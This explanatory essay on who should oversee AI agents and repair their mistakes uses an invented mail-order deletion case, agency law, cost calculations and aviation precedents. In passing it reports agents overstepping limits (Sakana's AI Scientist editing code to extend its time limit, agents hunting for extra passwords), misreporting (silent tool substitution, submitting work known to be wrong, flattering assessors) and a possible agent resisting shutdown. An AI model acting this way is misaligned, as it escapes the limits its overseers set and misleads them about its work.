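# Human oversight of AI agents: who must catch and repair their mistakes

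## What an AI agent does, how it fails and what recovery involves

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions toward a goal and carries them out with tools. It can run a command, change a database, send an email or make a payment, whereas a chatbot replies with text. It often takes several of these actions before anyone looks. Human oversight means setting limits on what agents may do, catching their mistakes and repairing the damage. People disagree about who should do this. Some say it is the job of whoever hands over the task. Others say it is the job of the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Still others would have software do most of the checking and send people only the exceptions.

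An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its user is the individual who gives it the task. A builder makes the model, the agent product or the agent's tools, and a deployer uses the agent in its own operations or offers it to customers. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

In an invented case, a mail-order company has an AI agent with access to its customer database. An employee types "remove the duplicate customer records", and twenty minutes later the agent reports that it has removed 1,140 duplicates. Sixty of those records belonged to current customers, whose parcels do not go out the next morning.

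### The loop

Anthropic describes in its developer documentation the loop that drives its coding agent, Claude Code. The model receives the task, its standing instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. It answers with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which answers again. The loop ends when an answer contains no tool request. In Anthropic's example, a user wants the agent to fix failing tests in a login module. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It opens two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that all three now pass.

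According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary run of this kind stops when Claude judges the task complete or needs more context, so nobody outside the loop decides that the work is finished.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) expresses the agent's loop as a formula: aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τₜ). The agent's policy π determines the next action a from the goal g and the trace τ, the record of all earlier reasoning, actions and results. Early mistakes are especially harmful because a wrong conclusion at step 3 stays in the trace and influences every later choice. Long runs can also lose information the agent still needs. When the trace outgrows what the model can take in, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, so an instruction like "never touch customers with open orders"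 can disappear halfway through a run.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a configured system of model, harness, environment and delegator. The harness is the software that feeds the model, runs its tool calls and manages its credentials. The delegator is the user or institution that grants authority. A weak model with an administrator's password can do more damage than a strong one with read-only access. For the same reason, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, separates what an agent can reach from how much it decides for itself in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The limits on reach (tools, permissions, budgets, time and data) are the agent's bounds, and its freedom to choose how to act within them is its autonomy.

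At the mail-order company, the model might begin the loop by requesting the customer list. It would then group the records that share a name and postal address, choose to keep the newest in each group and call a function that deletes the rest. After receiving the result "1,140 rows deleted", it would write its report. The employee supplied only a one-sentence request. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The model turns the goal into a plan, the tools carry out the plan, and either step can go wrong. Users therefore hand over discretion as well as labour, because the agent chooses the procedure.

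### Where errors enter

The agent at the mail-order company first misread the goal. The employee wanted the duplicates merged, so that one record would keep the order history of both, but the agent took "remove" to mean "delete". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a similar case from Anthropic's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a codebase, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In *FAMA* (2026), an agent processes a return when the customer wanted an exchange.

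The agent then wrongly assumed that two records with the same name and address must belong to one person, but a father and son can share both. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to a colleague.

The agent called the permanent delete function, although the company's database also has an archive function that hides a record but keeps it. IMDA lists several kinds of wrong tool call: a tool that does not exist, the wrong tool, and the right tool with the wrong input. A malformed request usually produces an error message, which gives the agent a chance to review it, but a well-formed call to the wrong tool runs without an error. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, includes cases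 of "silent tool substitution", in which the agent uses the wrong tool and presents the result as if it were right.

Finally, the agent misjudged how far its action would reach. It treated the table as a marketing list, but billing and dispatch also read from it every night. Anthropic calls this reach the "blast radius" and gives the example of an agent that treats a shared resource as a test copy.

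An agent can understand the user's goal and still take steps the user would never have approved, such as searching configuration files for other passwords after a login fails. Anthropic calls such actions overeager. Passi and Singh describe how the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, ran into the time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it. Clearer instructions might not have helped, but a limit that the agent could not change would have.

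### Error and failure

Engineers have long distinguished errors from failures, though everyday speech often doesn't. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Many errors never lead to one, as in a flight search described by Duan and colleagues. The agent clicks the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" there. It detects the problem at the next step and reopens the airline's page three steps later to resume the search, so the user would have seen nothing wrong.

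Errors that pass every check are a harder case. Passi and Singh watched biologists test an agent on video data from fruit flies. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one heavily labelled fly to represent all of them. By luck, that fly was close to the group's true mean, so the numbers fell within tolerance and the benchmark marked the run correct. The run passed the written test but was a failure by the laboratory's standards. The 2004 definition allows for this, because a service can also fail when its specification did not properly describe what people needed from it.

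At the mail-order company, the error began when father and son ended up in the same group. It had not yet affected anyone, and a quick look at recent orders would have been enough to separate them again. The deletion made the error much harder to correct. Repairing it that night would still have taken fairly little work, but nobody knew about it. The failure came the next morning, when dispatch had no address to print.

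Avižienis and colleagues use a third term, fault, for the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. As "adjudged" implies, identifying the cause takes judgment. One engineer might identify the fault as the employee's vague sentence and another as the permission to delete in bulk, so they would trace the error to different people.

### Six jobs of recovery

Recovery involves six jobs, each of which a different person or program could do. One is noticing that records are missing. Another is preventing further damage. The agent finished hours ago, so by morning this means delaying the next billing run and revoking the agent's password until the cause is clear.

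The next step is diagnosis, which differs from noticing because the symptom can be far from the cause. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) points out that a single wrong step can cascade before anything visible happens. Someone investigating the missing parcels can find that records are missing, but needs the trace to connect the missing records to the rule about names and addresses.

An administrator could use a rollback, which returns the table to an earlier saved state, but that would also erase every customer who signed up since. The administrator therefore has to restore only the sixty affected records. A rollback can't fix the late parcels, so the company needs a compensating action, a new act that offsets what it cannot reverse, such as free express delivery. It must also tell the affected customers, and probably the billing staff, and prevent a repeat, perhaps by removing the agent's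 permission to delete in bulk.

This division adapts the one in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST. That document divides incident handling into detecting, responding and recovering, alongside notification and lessons learned. Its examples all involve an attacker. The scheme applies to AI agents only by analogy, because an agent that deletes records with a valid password may not trigger any of the alarms that companies built for intruders.

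Software can do much of the work on this list. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built an incident-response system into the agent's own loop. After a tool call, the agent checks the state of its environment against rules written in ordinary language. One sample rule covers a sensitive file copied into an unprotected folder; the remedy is to delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files are exposed. The agent then ends its original task and drafts a new rule to block similar plans in future. In tests on three types of agent, detection, repair and prevention each succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. For this system to help the mail-order company, a person or model must already have written a rule about live customers disappearing from the table. The cycle also has no step for telling the customers.

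### Four senses of "responsible"

Ask who is responsible for the sixty records, and four different answers can all be true.

The word can mean that someone had the job. IMDA suggests dividing the jobs inside an organisation: leaders decide which uses and data to permit, product teams test and monitor the agent, security teams set the baseline protections, and users report problems promptly. The word can also mean that someone caused the harm, which can apply to many parties at once, including the agent that deleted the records, the employee who wrote one vague sentence and the administrator who granted the permission. More narrowly, it can mean that someone deserves blame, which normally requires that the person could have known better and acted otherwise. It can also mean that someone has to pay, which depends on law and contract. A company can owe its customers money even when nobody in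 it did anything blameworthy.

Confusing these senses causes problems. Passi and Singh borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who are better placed to take the blame than to prevent harm. An employee who is called a supervisor but can't see the deletion list would fit the description. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* recounts that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage after one of its AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment, and that Amazon blamed human error. The tool could have caused the deletion and a person's mistake could have allowed it. But these are answers to different questions, and a firm that has decided who is to blame still has to say whose job it was to check what the tool was doing.

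Zhu and Cai add that the customers didn't delegate anything to the agent or operate it, so an approval button or a log doesn't help them. The customers need separate channels for hearing about the harm, contesting it and getting a remedy.

### Where a design can put a person

"Human in the loop" is the usual name for a design in which a person must approve, correct or supply something before the system continues. IMDA describes a range of involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only audits afterwards. The person's place in this range determines what they can see.

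A person who sets limits beforehand sees only the task and a page of settings, none of the agent's actions. Claude Code lets its operator cap turns and spending and block particular tools. In the login example, a cap of two turns would have ended the run before the edit. Such limits can handle part of the job of stopping an agent and much of the job of preventing mistakes, but they don't assess whether a given action is sensible. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to limits written as instructions. One good reason is that instructions can be lost when a long conversation is summarised, which doesn't give the agent any permission it never had. At the mail-order company, withholding the delete function would have reduced a disaster to a minor problem.

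Someone who approves a plan reads a few lines of prose, such as "group by name and address, keep the newest, delete the rest." This is the best place to notice that the agent has misread the goal, because the person can refuse the plan before anything is deleted. But the person can't tell from the plan which customers fall into which group. Passi and Singh observe that agents often revise their plans mid-run, so the agent may follow a different plan from the one the person approved.

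A person who approves single actions steps in just before damage can happen. They have to notice a harmful action and stop it at the approval prompt, so much depends on how clearly the prompt describes the action. A delete command followed by 1,140 customer numbers is accurate but doesn't help the person decide. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, explains complex commands in plain language and mentions side effects. Frequent prompts also wear down attention, an effect called approval fatigue. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from 14 August 2026 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start with an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in the person's place. Enterprise customers had to switch it on themselves.

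Watching a run means following a live plan or a scrolling log. The watcher can notice an error, stop the run and begin to diagnose the problem if something on the screen stands out. A biologist in Passi and Singh's study checked data on walking flies with a plot of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in alternation, and if they did not, something earlier had gone wrong. A running count of deleted customers who had ordered in the past three months would give the mail-order company a similar check. How often people catch errors in practice has to be measured.

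In some designs, the agent calls the person. Claude Code's auto mode does this after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session; if no person is attached to the run, the run ends. The software has to detect the problem, and the person has to diagnose it from what the call contains and make whatever repairs are left. This works when the software detects a problem, but *AgentAbstain* records agents that carried out irreversible actions without asking for confirmation, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found agents that submitted work despite explicit evidence that it was wrong. The mail-order agent's trace showed no sign of trouble, so it would never have called.

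Auditors come in after the agent has finished, when it is too late to stop it. They see the result and the trace, and they can still do everything from noticing a mistake late to preventing a repeat. Reading the trace can be a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. But an auditor who read only the mail-order agent's report would have learned that 1,140 duplicates were gone.

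Deployers can mix these positions. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, 60 percent of the total, run without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must sign off before it acts. The agent does not handle the rest, which include security changes. Bulk deletion of customer records would not belong in the same group as password resets, but someone has to decide that before an employee asks the agent to do it.

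| Job | At the mail-order company | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that live customers are disappearing | The agent, an automated reviewer, the user, a dispatch clerk, a customer |
| Stop | Block the deletions, hold the billing run, withdraw the agent's access | A preset limit, an automated reviewer, the user, the database administrator |
| Diagnose | Trace the loss to the rule about names and addresses | The deployer's engineers, the builder, the agent in part |
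| Restore | Bring back sixty records and keep the newer ones | The database administrator, the agent under supervision, the builder if it holds the backups |
| Tell those affected | Write to the customers and warn the billing staff | The deployer, with software to send the messages |
| Prevent a repeat | Remove the right to delete in bulk, add a check on recent orders | The deployer, the builder, the user, software that drafts new rules |

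## The view that whoever delegates must set and watch the limits

On one view, the mail-order company should have been watching its agent, because it chose to hand over the task, decided what the agent could reach, and would have kept the savings if the run had gone well. On this view, the duty to oversee an agent stays with its principal. The company may buy software or hire people to help it watch, but it can't shift the duty to whoever sold it the agent.

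Companies that sell agents write this view into their terms. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run all the time and work across the apps a user connects. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users decide what access, authority and instructions a dot gets, and they are responsible for what it does on their behalf, including purchases. They must also provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing dots*, has a section headed "You're always in control". Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* likewise makes users responsible for what its browser agent does. Terms like these protect the seller, so they are poor evidence that the arrangement is good. In practice, OpenAI doesn't leave everything to the user, since its *How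 we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a dot acts.

Nadella (2026), the head of Microsoft, which both sells and runs AI models, makes a fuller argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He holds that we must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and that an organisation can't outsource responsibility for what a model does on its behalf, whatever the provider promises. In his view, companies should treat a model like a powerful insider, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. They should decide for themselves what it can access, and keep the controls outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. An authorised person should always be able to pause or stop it in the middle of a task.

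### What delegation costs

The reasoning behind the view is much older than AI agents. When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), the principal can't see everything the agent does, which economists call hidden action. The agent also has facts that the principal lacks, which they call hidden information. Both problems arose at the mail-order company. The employee never saw the deletions, and if each customer record included a date of birth, the AI agent had read two dates thirty years apart under the same name and the employee had not.

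Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, worked out what these problems cost. They were mainly interested in managers who run a company with shareholders' money, but they defined the relationship broadly, as one party engaging another to perform a service and giving it some authority to make decisions. This relationship creates three costs.

Monitoring is what the principal spends to control the agent's behaviour. Jensen and Meckling use the term to cover budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as well as watching, so withholding the delete function would count as monitoring even if nobody watched the agent. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, or to guarantee compensation for bad behaviour, as when a removal firm insures its customers' furniture. Residual loss is the harm that remains after the parties have spent a sensible amount on both.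 It is rarely zero, because at some point another hour of watching costs more than it saves. An uncaught mistake therefore doesn't prove that the principal was careless.

An AI agent owns nothing, so it can't post a bond, but its seller can and in some areas does. In its terms, OpenAI promises to cover its business customers, with exceptions, if a third party claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. The section on agents has no comparable promise about deleted records or mistaken purchases. Because sellers offer so little bonding, the principal has to choose how much to spend on monitoring and how much loss to accept.

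### Why pay and punishment don't carry over

Principals use rewards and penalties as well as monitoring to keep human agents careful. A sales manager earns commission, a lawyer can lose a licence, and a contractor who botches one job may not get the next. Kolt (2025) reviews these devices in the law article *Governing AI Agents* and finds that most depend on the agent caring about what it could gain or lose. AI agents don't by default value money, freedom or reputation, so neither a bonus nor a fine gives them a reason to take more care.

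Engineers could try to build such motives in, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, which is the problem incentive pay is meant to solve. An agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

Rewards also address a problem more typical of human agents, who often do harm because they have interests of their own. An AI agent more often does harm because it can't do the job. For example, a customer-service agent may give out wrong information about company policy when a question is unfamiliar, and a bonus would not teach it the policy. Kolt acknowledges limited but growing evidence that some AI systems pursue ends of their own, and such systems would pose both problems.

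A principal can still dismiss an AI agent by no longer using it, though this is expensive once a business depends on it. Dismissing an employee also influences the remaining staff, because they see what happened to a colleague. But the next run of the same model will behave much like the last one unless somebody changes its instructions, tools or training.

When pay, reputation and punishment have little effect on an agent, the principal can still limit the agent and check what it does, and must rely on these powers more than with an employee. But Kolt doesn't conclude that principals should simply monitor agents more closely. Monitoring takes a lot of effort when an agent works at machine speed, some business decisions are hard to judge even afterwards, and noticing a problem doesn't prevent it.

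Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more hopeful than Kolt about how well those tools can work. They argue that software can monitor an AI agent better than one person can monitor another. Agents also reach many outside services through an API, an interface that accepts only certain requests. A shop can set up its API to reject any sale below cost, whereas an employer who tells a clerk not to sell below cost can't be sure the clerk will obey. Somebody at the shop still has to decide what "below cost" means and keep the figure up to date.

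### What the principal authorised

To judge whether an agent overstepped, someone has to know what it was free to do. The law of agency covers this in detail, and US lawyers usually take its rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the common law. Under the *Restatement*, an agent must be a person, organisation or similar entity, so the rules apply to AI agents only by analogy.

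Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent it may do, and whatever is necessary or incidental to that. Kolt explains that the agent must interpret its instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification. In Kolt's example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify the platform, the customers or the kind of marketing. For the mail-order agent, reading the customer table was plainly incidental to removing duplicates, but deleting the son's record because he shared a name and address with his father was not, although the employee's instruction didn't rule it out.

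An agent has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act. Suppose the mail-order company lets its agent answer customers from the official address, with a private instruction never to promise a refund above $100. A customer who is promised $300 can't know about the instruction and has good reason to think the company has made an offer. A limit on the payment system would stop the money from going out, but the customer would still have the promise. The company therefore has to consider what it lets the agent say as well as what it lets the agent spend.

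Human agents generally may not pass on the work delegated to them. Kolt gives two exceptions, one for when the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents and one for emergencies in which the agent can't reach the principal. An agent who appoints a sub-agent answers to the principal for what the sub-agent does. An AI agent that starts five helper agents can't answer to anybody in that way. If a person has to be responsible, the obvious candidate is whoever started the chain of delegation. Kolt also asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the AI agent that created it or to the human principal too. If the principal gives no instruction on this, the software's default settings apply.

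A log can show what the agent did, but not whether the principal wanted it. A user who asks an agent to clean up old branches knows whether that includes the ones on the shared server. The builder doesn't know, and couldn't have worked it out beforehand. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that providers can't anticipate how their customers will use an agent, and that even the principal would find it impractical to write every contingency into the task. Some of the principal's wishes will become clear only when the principal looks at what the agent has proposed or done.

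Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a trip. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that leaves out the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Payment systems can now record a user's approval with a cryptographic signature, but the signature doesn't show that the agent understood what the family wanted. Wagman would have users state their priorities and the conditions under which the agent must stop, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." Only the family can give those instructions, but it doesn't follow that they should bear the whole loss. Wagman wants the industry to settle in advance who bears it.

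### Outputs, steps and bounds

A principal can check what an agent produced, what it did along the way, or what it was able to do.

Checking the output is usually quickest. Anyone who reads the holiday itinerary will notice the wrong weekend. But an output can look right when the method was wrong, as in the fruit-fly analysis, or leave out what matters, as the mail-order agent's report did. Checking the output also happens too late to prevent a deletion.

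Checking each step can expose a bad method before it does damage, but the work grows with every action. It also requires someone who can tell a good step from a bad one. Kolt quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that a principal who picks an agent for its specialised knowledge can never hope to check its performance completely. A company may well use an AI agent for database work because it has no database engineer. Gabison and Xian add that language models can flatter or mislead the people who assess them. A supervisor who relies on the agent's own account of its steps is exposed to both risks. For this reason, Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave a record that the model can't alter.

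Checking the bounds means looking at the agent's tools, accounts, budget and data. The owner of the mail-order company may not know how to compare customer records, but can see that the task doesn't require a tool for permanent deletion. The check also doesn't depend on the agent's explanations. However, it can't catch a mistake that fits inside the bounds. A $5,000 limit won't stop an agent from booking the wrong weekend if it costs no more than the right one.

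So the principal needs some of each. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026), a guide for heads of security, suggests working out the mixture by thinking of an AI system as a very new, very junior colleague who is clever, eager and sometimes remarkably unintelligent. Before giving that colleague a consequential job, a manager would decide when they must stop and check, and what they must show so the manager can tell whether they are on track.

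### Limits that move

The limits a principal sets for an agent tend to widen in practice, often without anyone deciding that they should, so the principal can't set them once and then forget about them.

People widen the limits to save themselves trouble. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always allow" option, available for some personal accounts, which lets the agent take supported actions without asking again. Someone who chooses it after approving one sensible change has also approved changes they haven't seen. OpenAI doesn't offer this option to members of workspaces managed by an organisation, and a saved approval doesn't override other restrictions. For workspace agents, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes human approval as the default for actions that write or change data. But whoever builds an agent can change this default, and a colleague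 who uses the agent later may not realise it has been changed.

The same guide shows why an agent's limits can be hard to determine. The data an agent can reach depends on permissions in the original system, the access given to each app, the connections administrators have enabled and how the agent signs in. Different people may control these settings. An administrator who opens a folder to the sales team for an unrelated reason may also open it to the team's agent.

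A tool can also give an agent access to something the user thought they had blocked. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the agent may use the live web browser to act in Gmail or Google Docs even when the user has disconnected the related app.

Agents can also find new access on their own. If an overeager agent searches for other passwords and finds one, it can reach more than anyone granted it, and the settings page won't show the change. Sub-agents add to the problem because each may malfunction or come under attack separately. Kolt cites other researchers' warning that stopping an agent may require intervening on its sub-agents too.

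Stopping an agent can also fail simply because the user is offline. Google warns that if a scheduled action runs at such a time, the user may be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended task, and it advises against scheduling anything important or sensitive. This falls short of Nadella's demand for a brake that always works. It also casts doubt on the claim that users are in control, since the user is responsible for the task but may be unable to stop it. The user can still avoid the risk by not scheduling the task, which is one way of setting limits.

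A principal therefore has to review the limits whenever someone connects a new tool, edits an approval rule or gives the agent a different kind of job. Changes like the administrator's folder don't alert the principal, so a review on a fixed date makes sense too.

### When a check is worth making

Nobody can check everything, and a simple calculation helps to decide what to leave alone. Let p be the chance of a serious error, d the chance that the check notices it, s the share of the loss that someone can still avoid at that point, L the size of the loss and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

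p × d × s × L > c

Suppose one database clean-up in a thousand deletes the records of active customers, and each such error costs $50,000 in lost orders, repairs and refunds. A supervisor who reads the deletion list beforehand would notice the error eight times in ten, and stopping the agent at that point would avoid 90 percent of the loss. The check is therefore worth 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $36 per clean-up. It costs $10 of the supervisor's time, so the company should do the check.

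The result fits Jensen and Meckling's accounts. Without the check, the company spends nothing on monitoring and loses an average of $50 per clean-up. The check adds $10 in monitoring costs but cuts the average loss to $14, so the total falls from $50 to $24. The remaining $14 is residual loss, and spending another $20 to try to remove it would cost the company more than it could save.

Changing one number at a time gives quite different answers.

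| Situation | p | d | s | L | Value of the check | Worth $10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor reads the list before the deletion | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.9 | $50,000 | $36 | Yes |
| The supervisor skims it and notices one error in five | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.9 | $50,000 | $9 | No |
| The supervisor reads it the next morning | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $50,000 | $4 | No |
| The agent is working in an unfamiliar database | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.9 | $50,000 | $360 | Yes |
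| The agent can archive records but not delete them | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.9 | $500 | $0.36 | No |

The second row shows that an approval prompt is a safeguard only if people read it. If they stop, d falls and the same $10 buys very little. In the last row, a tighter bound has made the check unnecessary, which is a far better reason to skip it than inattention.

Principals will seldom know these numbers well. A one-in-a-thousand error may not turn up in several hundred runs, so a clean record is weaker evidence of a low p than it seems. The cost c should include the time people lose to false alarms and waiting for an answer. The sum also counts a single $50,000 loss as no worse than fifty losses of $1,000, but it is worse for a firm that the large loss would bankrupt.

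A bigger difficulty is deciding whose losses to include in L. The sixty customers lose something when their parcels don't arrive, and a company that counts only its own refunds will check too little. Legal rules that make principals pay for an agent's acts, or for supervising it negligently, are one way to make the company count the customers' losses too.

### Whether watching cancels the gain

The obvious objection is that people delegate so they can stop paying attention. Wagman raises it about ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026. The service lets agents pay merchants, but a person must approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval each time is only "a faster checkout button". Kolt cites a related problem from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who find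 something circular in relying on people to monitor systems meant to outperform them.

By the calculation above, a principal should leave many actions alone, so the duty to watch does not mean approving every action. If it did, the objection would be hard to answer. Desai and Riedl mention a newspaper story about an agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Suppose an agent makes that sort of mistake on one grocery order in twenty and the whole $31 is wasted. With the same chances of noticing the mistake and avoiding the loss, a check is worth about $1.12. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, that justifies a little over two minutes of checking, which is enough to glance at the basket but not to compare egg prices.

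Setting limits costs even less, because one decision covers many actions. Suppose the mail-order agent does twenty clean-ups a month, and a monthly review of its permissions costs $50, or $2.50 per clean-up. If the review restricts the agent to archiving, the average loss per clean-up is 50 cents without any further check. The review and the losses together cost $3 per clean-up, compared with $24 when a supervisor reads each deletion list. If the same work would take an employee two days, the company keeps nearly all the money it hoped to save.

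Desai and Riedl also describe a founder who used AI tools to set up a shopping site, write advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, the founder honoured them, and kept testing the software to prevent further errors. The *New York Times* described the business as a $1.8 billion company. This founder could watch an agent, pay for its mistakes and still succeed, though one case doesn't show what happens on average.

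The objection holds for some tasks. The principal may gain nothing by delegating if an error would do serious harm, tighter bounds would make the agent useless, and a reliable check would mean redoing the work. Gabison and Xian cite research that people tend not to delegate very high-stakes tasks. The biologists studying fruit flies could quickly compare leg movements on a plot, so it was worth handing the video analysis to an agent. If they could only have checked the results by measuring every fly again by hand, they might as well have done the analysis themselves.

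## The view that builders and deployers must carry the duty

The employee at the mail-order company typed one sentence and got a short report back. They had no list of deletions to read, no way to check the deletions against recent orders and no warning before the records disappeared. Watching more closely would not have helped, even if the company called this person the agent's supervisor. The builder decided what the agent would display and when it would pause, and the deployer decided what it could reach, who would supervise it and how much time they would have. On this view, the duty belongs to the builder and the deployer because their decisions determine whether anyone can catch a mistake.

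The mail-order company is both the agent's principal and its deployer, so it owes its customers some supervision whichever view is right. The views differ on whether it can meet that duty by putting an employee in charge of the agent, and on what the builder also owes. They differ more when a private person uses one of OpenAI's dots, because OpenAI is then both builder and deployer, but its terms make the user responsible for oversight.

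### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the system instead, because the technology appears faultless and the nearest operator appears to be at fault.

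Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, which the autopilot needed to work, and the Airbus A330's computer switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from making dangerous moves. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, a condition called a stall, which pilots correct by pushing the nose down.

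The cockpit made this remedy hard to find. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose to an extreme angle, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

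French investigators described a combination of causes, including the feedback from the plane's systems and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. In one story, CNN reported only in the second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish finds the same tendency in aviation rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the computer controls. For certification, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. A bad handover therefore doesn't count as an autopilot fault, and only the pilot is left to blame. An approval prompt can have the same effect. If the mail-order agent had displayed 1,140 customer numbers and the employee had clicked "allow", the builder could say that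 its safeguard had worked.

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the crash of Flight 447. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors had concentrated on poor training and on the companies' failure to follow up earlier sensor flaws. The verdict fits Elish's reading, but it came 17 years after the crash and may not stand. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, and both said they would appeal the conviction to France's highest court.

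Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and a *New York Times* headline blamed a computer mistake. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and investigators had worked on the case for months before the public heard of it. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident attracts attention at once and an operator seems to have been in control. Both conditions could easily hold for an employee who gave an agent an instruction twenty minutes before a mass deletion. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, so the argument is about how organisations assign responsibility and isn't a case for abandoning automation.

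### Rules that put a person in charge

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automation by requiring a person to supervise it, as the EU does for high-risk systems in its AI Act. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Others require officials to use their own discretion. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight but don't define it.

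Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people mostly can't do what the rules expect. In the studies Green reviews, people, including experts, often followed a program's bad advice and overrode its good advice. There are exceptions, such as child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who corrected many of an algorithm's errors.

The second flaw follows from the first. If the supervision doesn't work, a rule requiring it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets its owners blame the supervisors. Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had relied on it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that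 the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to buy a system known to have low accuracy on Black faces, or to use it in a city with a large Black population.

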